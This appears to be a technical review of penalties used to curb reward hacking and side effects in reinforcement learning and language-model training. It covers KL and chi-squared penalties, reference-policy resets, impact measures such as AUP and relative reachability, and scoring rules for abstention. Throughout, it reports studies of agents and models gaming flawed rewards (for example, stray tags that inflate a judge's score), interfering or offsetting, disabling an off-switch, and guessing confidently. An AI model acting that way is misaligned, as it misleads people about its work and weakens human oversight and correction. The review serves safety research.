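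The proof raises the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, otherwise keeping relative probabilities the same. The average reward rises by at least about $c$, because these responses each score more than $t$. The penalty is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their total probability increased. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty goes to zero as the threshold rises.

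Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ under the reference policy is $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 are then one in a billion. A policy that produces them once in 100 responses gains at least about 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. A second policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least about 10, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, each policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the second policy behaves like the reference policy 99,999 times in 100,000, so if the extreme scores are errors, true quality has barely changed. The objective also has no best policy in this case, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

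Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues think this wouldn't help. Once the average reward is large, a model can earn more reward within the same KL limit by making its rare exploits more extreme, even if its ordinary answers get worse.

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 chatbot responses with one of them. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for text that one reward model would overrate. A policy that used their best find in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They did not search all possible text, so rarer exploits may exist.

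The theorem establishes that a bad policy exists, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it. The theorem also doesn't apply to bounded rewards, such as a verifier's 1 or 0, although verifiers make errors too. For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that a weak enough penalty lets true quality rise without limit, but only if the errors are independent of quality. In earlier experiments, quality eventually fell as training pushed a reward model's score upwards. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on quality, a dependence that a KL penalty does not fix.

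### Chi-squared penalties and visited states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) observes that designers choose a substitute reward because it correlates with the true one in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. But when self-driving cars were trained to raise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps stayed stuck. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a penalty for departing from human driving could prevent it.

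One proposal replaces the usual KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1$ over the current policy's behaviour. This divergence uses the ratio itself where KL uses the logarithm, so it is far larger for behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. Raising a response's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 24.3, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 gives 0.96. The proposed penalty is proportional to the square root of the divergence, which is 4.9 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

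This would also close much of Kwa and colleagues' loophole. The two policies in the example above have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. If the reward has finite variance under the reference policy, the average reward can't rise by more than the reward's standard deviation under that policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The loophole can remain for heavy-tailed rewards with infinite variance.

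The other change is to compare which states the agent visits and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only the agent's choice of action in each state, but small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by the usual measure, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

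With both changes, Laidlaw and colleagues can prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the improvement over the reference policy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the true reward and the proxy reward used in its place. If the correlation is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 1, a rise of more than 0.6 standard deviations in the proxy guarantees that the true reward has also improved. They also show that penalties on actions alone can't give this kind of guarantee in general.

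They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and diabetes results are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomato-watering robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
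| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty did worse than not training at all in every environment, and every penalty prevented most of the damage. In the pandemic and diabetes simulations, penalties on actions did little more than preserve the reference policy, whereas penalties on visited states allowed real improvement. The choice between KL and chi-squared usually mattered less than the choice between actions and states. For the chatbot, the difference of 0.13 between KL and chi-squared is smaller than the spread of the KL runs. The chatbot results include only penalties on actions, because a chatbot that gives one answer to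 one prompt has no later states to visit, so penalties on actions and on states coincide. They would differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

Each figure in the table comes from the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer who needs a substitute reward can't do this, because the true reward isn't available. Chi-squared penalties and penalties on visited states also worked over a wider range of strengths, which helps when the best strength is unknown. Penalties on visited states are harder to implement because they need a second network to estimate how the agent's states differ from those of the reference policy.

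### Dropping the penalty

Developers of reasoning models soon began to omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a chatbot should stay close to its starting point, but that the restriction is unnecessary for a model learning to reason at length, which has to move far from it. Its reward comes from checking the final answer, so there is no reward model to exploit. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because the reference model no longer has to process every sampled response. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes that step as potentially expensive at scale.

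Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested when this is safe. They trained two small Qwen models on math word problems, once using a fixed rule to check answers and once using another language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy in percent.

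| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the rule set the reward, the KL penalty held the smaller model back and made little difference to the larger one. When the judge set it, the larger model ended up far below its starting accuracy without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues ran the larger model only once per setting. They saw models produce stray brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge scored highly. Their alternative needs no reference policy. It penalises the size of the gradient to keep training away from narrow peaks in the reward, where they expect the judge's errors to be. In these tests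 it did better than the KL penalty even where the KL penalty had helped.

A reliable verifier does not always make the penalty unnecessary, though. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found only small differences with and without it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. But in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which trained models to reason about space in videos, removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a $\beta$ of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. A coefficient that small hardly changes which policy is best, so it must have helped by stabilizing training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) suggests that the starting model explains part of the disagreement. It says that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to models straight from pretraining, and that a model that has already learned to reason from examples still benefits from the penalty.

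### Moving the reference policy

*Scaling Up RL* kept the penalty but found that it came to dominate the loss as the model moved away from its starting point. The paper therefore periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser. DeepSeek did much the same when training DeepSeek-R1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates the reference at intervals, while *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average that gradually follows the model. In a sense, this is a return to older practice. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that PPO originally compared each policy with the previous one, and that fixing the reference at the initial model became standard only in chatbot training.

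If every round of training reached its optimum, $i$ rounds with resets would multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ $i$ times, which gives

$$\pi_i(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference policy and a coefficient of $\beta/i$. In the example with $\beta=2$, the probability of the better response rises from 0.01 to 0.11 after one round, 0.60 after two and 0.95 after three. In theory, a developer could therefore use a smaller $\beta$ instead of the resets.

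Resetting the reference policy and keeping it fixed can give different results in practice. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on a summarisation task with four models, using a stronger reward model to judge the summaries. For the smaller of the two Pythia models, with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and none of the fixed penalties they tried, weak or strong, matched this. Resets also raised the win rates of two other models, by 8 and 16 percentage points, but made no real difference to the fourth. Ackermann and colleagues explain that after the reward levels off in each round, the gradient shrinks and the model settles in a region where the reward model is more accurate, so the next round starts with better feedback.

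*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, which doesn't require errors in the reward. A policy can lose its best response while its average reward rises. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, a slightly worse one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6, and twenty others with a reward of 0 share the remaining probability. One exact policy-gradient step of size 1 raises the average reward from 0.740 to 0.753 but lowers the best response's probability from 0.200 to 0.197, because the more common response gains faster. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this continues until the best response is exponentially rare. The gradient then almost vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

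A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this. The policy can get within 0.01 of the highest possible reward only if $\beta$ is also about 0.01, and a penalty that weak has no noticeable effect until most of the damage is done. With resets, $\beta$ can be large, because each round needs only a small improvement. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round comes close enough to its optimum, then on most prompts the policy remains at least half as likely as the original model to give a best response. For a simplified policy that adjusts weights on fixed features, the number of steps then grows only polynomially as the target gets stricter. The slow case is a worst case, and the theory does not establish how often it occurs with real models.

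Evidence from larger training recipes is harder to interpret because they tend to change several things at once. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains a model to reason step by step in a new language, reports a substantial loss of performance after removing resets and the KL penalty together.

Resets also defeat the penalty's original purpose, which was to keep the model where the reward is reliable. Suppose a flawed response has a probability of 0.001 and the reward model overrates it by 1. With $\beta=1$ and a fixed reference policy, its probability never rises above about 0.003. After ten rounds with resets, it would be 0.96, although no single round moved the policy far from the previous one. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions, with a language model as the judge, resets had no consistent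 advantage over a fixed reference policy. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, had a win rate of 44.2% with no penalty, 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with a fixed reference policy.

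## Penalties for changing the world from a reference state

A penalty for departing from a reference policy helps only if the designer has a policy worth staying close to. A designer who sends a new robot across a room may have no such policy but still want the furniture intact. Side-effect penalties therefore compare states of the world instead of policies.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a reason to expect a penalty on change to work. Our surroundings are already fairly good by our own standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. A designer can then penalise change in general without listing every kind of damage in advance.

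Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a study from DeepMind, write the agent's total reward as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the reference state, $d$ is the distance between them and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A weighted penalty allows necessary damage even when it is irreversible, which a flat ban on irreversible changes would not. Suppose a robot gains 50 for making an omelette, loses 1 for a detour around a vase, and loses 5 for breaking anything. It will break the eggs and walk around the vase.

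### Three reference states

The simplest reference state is the starting state, the state of the world when the agent began. For a coding agent, this might be a snapshot of the company's files. The starting state works well as a reference if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes that people or natural processes make, and the agent can avoid it by preventing or undoing those changes. The coding agent would have a reason to undo its colleagues' edits.

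To test for this, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents penalized for distance from the starting state took the dish off the belt under two of the three distance measures tested. The third measure was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so removing the dish could not lower the penalty.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference as departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing, for any purpose other than the task. One can test whether a penalty encourages interference by setting the task reward to zero everywhere. If some policy then scores higher than the default one, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

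The inaction state is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. An agent that does nothing stays at distance zero, which is the best possible score, so in a world without chance events it has no incentive to interfere. However, an agent whose task is to improve something is penalized for as long as the improvement lasts.

Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break at step 5 of a 20-step episode. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, which it does at step 2. The agent also receives a penalty of 2 for each step on which the vase is intact but would have been broken without the agent. If the agent puts the vase back immediately, the vase breaks at step 8.

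| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off for good | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Takes it off, then puts it back | 50 | 6 | 44 |

The best plan is to save the vase, collect the reward and then let the vase break. A heavier penalty strengthens the incentive to do this. With a penalty of 4 per step, saving the vase for good returns −14, which is less than not saving it, while saving it and then letting it break still returns 38. Offsetting is the term for undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions to get closer to the reference state.

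*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this with a third reference state, the stepwise inaction state, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it makes the change. If every action that changes what happens to the vase carries a penalty of 2, rescuing the vase for good returns 48, and putting it back lowers the return to 46.

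This comparison misses delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it shatters, skipping the latest action would not have saved it. The usual remedy is a rollout, which simulates both states forward with the agent idle, so that the agent is penalized immediately for differences that would appear later.

Rollouts create their own problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate in their 2020 paper with an agent that has to go shopping. If the agent leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized at that point. The broken vase then becomes the default outcome, and the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. If the distance measure counts improvements as well as losses, closing the door even adds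 a penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. With the inaction state as the reference, the agent would close the door. Offsetting an earlier action is therefore desirable here, but not in the conveyor belt example, where keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the task.

### Measuring the distance

An obvious measure of distance is how hard it would be to get from the current state $s_t$ back to the reference state $s'_t$. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is the expected value of $\gamma^N$ when the best policy needs $N$ steps. $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The unreachability measure is $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$.

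Any irreversible action takes this measure to its maximum of 1. Breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, so after the first vase the agent has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead looks at every state $s$ that the agent might want to reach later:

$$d_{\text{RR}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}\max\left\{0,\;R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s)\right\}$$

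The measure is the average loss of reachability across all $M$ states. Because it takes the maximum with 0, it penalizes the agent for lost options but doesn't reward it for new ones.

If a room has ten vases, each intact or permanently broken, and we ignore everything else and any discount, it has $2^{10}=1024$ possible states. All are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, for a distance of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking all ten gives 0.999. So the distance is larger for ten broken vases than for one, but the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, with weights learned from human feedback.

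Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns the best return $Q_i(s,a)$ that it could get on each one after taking action $a$. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

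where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ is the weight. The denominator turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could achieve by staying idle. If each of ten auxiliary rewards depends on one particular vase, an action that breaks one vase costs a tenth as much as an action that breaks all ten.

Turner and colleagues assume that designers will make mistakes in the task reward and correct them later. A correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment needed for the corrected task. Nobody knows the correct reward in advance, but breaking a machine hinders every goal that requires it, so preserving the agent's ability to pursue many goals probably also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one. In their experiments, each auxiliary reward function assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, and five such functions were enough to prevent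 the side effect in one test.

Because the formula takes the absolute value, it penalises the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Penalising gains helps the designers keep their ability to stop the agent and correct it, although a more capable agent could serve the correct reward better. Suppose the agent will be switched off unless it disables the off-switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With $\gamma=0.996$, staying on forever has a value of 250 and being off has a value of 0. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise disabling the switch, since the agent loses no options by doing so, but AUP penalises the increase from 0 to 250.

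This works only with a rollout. An agent that idles for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so idling is worth 249. Comparing the two actions without a rollout therefore gives a difference of 1.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can discourage an agent from making useful changes more than penalizing losses does.

### Which combinations pass small tests

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. These test whether the agent can reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch, whether it can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and whether it leaves alone a pallet on its way to a person. In the off-switch test, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task undone.

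| Method | Reference state | Agent pays for | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Losses and gains | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Losses and gains | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
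| AUP | Starting | Losses and gains | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP | Inaction | Losses and gains | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent without a penalty passes the last two tests because only a badly designed penalty would give an agent a reason to return the vase or stop the pallet. Relative reachability fails two tests because of its reference state and because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's choices on both points, so the table is evidence for those choices, but not that measuring goals works better than measuring reachable states.

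The 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this. With the stepwise inaction state, relative reachability and AUP's measure both passed the sushi, vase and crate tests. Unreachability failed the crate test with every reference state, because pushing the crate in any direction made the original state unreachable. Relative reachability without discounting also passed the vase test with the inaction state, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty and had nothing to offset.

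In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, an AUP agent that used the starting state as its baseline disabled the switch, but in Krakovna and colleagues' version, no agent with that baseline did. The result seems to depend on implementation details.

Krakovna and colleagues also used a hidden score, which measured what the designer really wanted, to choose $\beta$ for each variant. A designer with a new task has no such score, so failing these tests is stronger evidence against a variant than passing them is in its favor.

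Their 2020 method turns the penalty into a reward. It assumes that a random future task will follow the present one in the same world, and rewards the agent for how quickly it could complete that task. If the agent needs $n$ steps and an agent starting from the inaction state needs $n'$, the reward without chance events is $\min(\gamma^n,\gamma^{n'})$. The corresponding penalty term in relative reachability is $\max(0,\gamma^{n'}-\gamma^n)$. The two add up to $\gamma^{n'}$, which the agent can't influence because it depends only on the inaction state. The reward and the penalty therefore give the agent the same incentives.

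An exact version of this method avoided both interference and side effects in the grids small enough to compute. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the same reward was less reliable, causing 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase test and 1.04 in the hardest puzzle, compared with 1 and 3 for an agent without the extra reward. Comparing the agent with the inaction state reduced interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

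### SafeLife

Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impossible in a large environment. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent is rewarded for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It gets no reward for green patterns, but many of them are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them.

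Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the green cells after the episode with those in a copy of the level where the agent never acted. They sample 1,000 successive states from each, because the patterns may keep moving. They use this score only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells in particular.

The training penalty was the simplest possible, $\lambda$ for every cell that differs from its starting state. The table shows the average share of the task completed and the damage to green patterns as a share of the maximum. For navigation, in which the agent only has to find the exit, the first figure is the share of levels completed.

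| Task | $\lambda$ | Completed | Green damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Removing patterns | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| | 2 | 53% | 10% |
| Navigation | 0 | 64% | 62% |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 65% |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 75% |

In the first two tasks, where nothing moves at the start, the penalty made the agent safer but reduced its performance. In levels with spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random, the penalty led to large-scale interference. In removal levels with spawners, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new cells to bring the level closer to its starting state.

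In navigation levels, one route passes through fragile green patterns and another through yellow ones that soon repair themselves. A safe agent would take the yellow route, but the immediate effects of a step look similar on both. Even a mild penalty almost stopped agents from finding the exit and did not protect the green patterns. This was partly because these agents had no memory and easily got caught in loops.

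Further training runs at many penalty weights did not improve navigation. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking such runs, reports that larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but agents did not reliably take the yellow route at any weight. Changing the discount factor made little difference. In creation levels with spawners, every agent scored worse than one that did nothing, using a formula that combined reward, speed and side effects. The article does not specify the reference state, so these results may not apply to every kind of penalty.

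AUP did better on some of the other tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) replaced the many random reward functions with one that required no knowledge of the task. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward each action would let it collect. Finally, it trained on the real task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

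In creation levels with spawners, AUP earned 111% of the reward of the same algorithm (PPO) without a penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. The starting-state penalty usually earned nothing there. On the easiest creation levels, AUP caused 28% of the side effects and earned slightly more reward than PPO. AUP reduced side effects less on creation levels with more green cells, where it caused 63% of them and earned less reward, and on removal levels, where it prevented only about a quarter of them. In the levels without spawners, the starting-state penalty earned less reward than AUP but prevented more side effects, as expected when the agent causes every difference from the starting state.

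Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels used for training and did not test navigation tasks. Results also varied with the set of levels. In a second experiment on the easiest creation levels, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Adding auxiliary rewards made the results worse, although it had helped in the small gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. AUP also shapes only the behavior the agent ends up learning, so the agent can still cause serious damage during training.

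### Inferring what people want to keep

All these penalties treat a change as bad without evidence that anyone minds it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) looks for this evidence in the starting state. If people have lived in a room for years and a fragile vase in the middle is still whole, they have probably been walking around it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that a person acted in the environment before the robot arrived and tended to choose actions that served the person's own reward. It describes that reward by weights $\theta$ on features such as the number of broken vases, and finds the weights that make the observed state $s_0$ most likely:

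$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\log\sum_{\text{past}}p(\text{past},s_0\mid\theta)$$

The sum runs over every sequence of actions that could have led to $s_0$. Suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would have broken it on half of all trips. Each trip that leaves it intact doubles the odds that the person cares about it, so ten such trips multiply the odds by 1,024. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its designer specified.

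In a room with a moving toy train, Shah and colleagues' robot walked to its destination without touching the train. A robot penalized for any change from the starting features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Relative reachability, with the inaction state as its reference, avoided breaking the train but failed when people wanted a change. In one test, the train needed a new battery, which the specified reward didn't mention. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred from a missing battery and a running train that someone wanted the train to run, so it replaced the battery. Relative reachability failed this test because it treated using up the battery as a side effect.

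The method fails if the person would have avoided the damage without trying. When the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, it would have survived whether or not they cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that they did. The robot broke the vase, while the simpler penalties protected it. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot a hand-written list of features and full knowledge of how the world works, both of which are unrealistic outside small tests.

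### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how harmful it is. They describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases a little poison and an equally productive one releases a lot of oxygen, the agent chooses the poison. Lowering the penalty's weight doesn't reverse this choice, and raising it far enough makes the agent shut down the plant. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) could avoid the problem with auxiliary rewards that reflect the harm of each substance, but the designer would then have to specify the values that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. Inferring those values from the starting state would only partly help, because it works only for harms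 that people had a chance to avoid.

To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 to keep the inaction state as the reference and reward the agent for every step on which the task remains done. In the vase example, a reward of 3 for each step with an intact vase would outweigh the penalty of 2, so the agent would leave the vase safe. They consider this reasonable because the designer only has to describe what the agent should achieve.

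Lindner and colleagues raise three difficulties. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other damage. Some tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph of the environment, so that the agent is allowed to undo its other effects but not the consequences of reaching the goal. This requires someone to supply the graph, and they have no version for tasks without a goal state.

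Doing nothing is also a poor default for an agent in continuous control of something, such as a car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the default need not be safe, because an outcome that the agent doesn't cause is not its side effect. This argument is more convincing for a bystander than for an agent that is already driving. If the rollout is long enough to include the crash that doing nothing would cause, AUP would treat even ordinary steering as a huge change, because steering preserves the abilities that the crash would destroy. Rollouts in general have a similar flaw. An agent that considers a jump has to assume that it will do nothing once it is in mid-air, not even prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's current policy, and using expert knowledge to design a safe default, though this takes time and isn't always possible.

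In a chaotic environment, where any movement may eventually change the weather, every action leads far from the inaction state. The agent then either stays still or has a penalty too weak to prevent real harm. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, instead of two exact histories. SafeLife's scoring already does something similar, but only for testing.

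Krakovna and colleagues show that comparing average outcomes can miss side effects. Suppose a person comes into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen and keep the vase intact the rest of the time. But an agent that kept the person out and broke the vase itself 10% of the time would produce the same probability of a broken vase. Ruling this out requires holding chance events fixed in the comparison, which Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do outside a simulator.

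The designer also has to choose the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the range of good weights may be so narrow that one step down takes the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The Weights & Biases runs on removing patterns in SafeLife illustrate the danger. Below a weight of about 0.35, the exact value hardly mattered. Above it, performance fell quickly, and side effects fell only at still higher weights, so no weight gave both good performance and safety. Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent could instead stop when the penalty is high and ask a person whether the change is acceptable, which would depend less on the exact weight.

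## Penalties for wrong answers and the choice to abstain

An agent can avoid a penalty for side effects by doing nothing, and a language model can avoid a penalty for wrong answers by saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one $-L$ and abstaining 0. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected score of $p-(1-p)L$. This is above zero only if

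$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for $L=1$, 0.75 for $L=3$ and 0.9 for $L=9$. Without a penalty it is 0, so any guess that might be right is worth making. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

A designer can set the same threshold without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.75, as with a penalty of 3.

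### Why guessing pays on most tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. Some of the errors come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

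Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use these scores to choose between models or training methods will favour the ones that guess.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three columns give percentages of all questions, and the others give scores calculated from those percentages under different penalties for wrong answers.

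| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, $L=0$ | Score, $L=1$ | Score, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The guessing model scores two points higher than the cautious model if wrong answers carry no penalty, but a penalty of 0.05 per wrong answer puts the cautious model ahead. Even the cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so at $L=1$ it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

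Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks keep their questions but state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. For a confidence threshold $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$. (Their 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) A single model can then do well at every penalty, guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining more often when the penalty is high.

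Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 respond to penalties for wrong answers on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They stated the scoring rule as partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero that a model would get by never answering.

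The study also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. On the ordinary test, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would count against it. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

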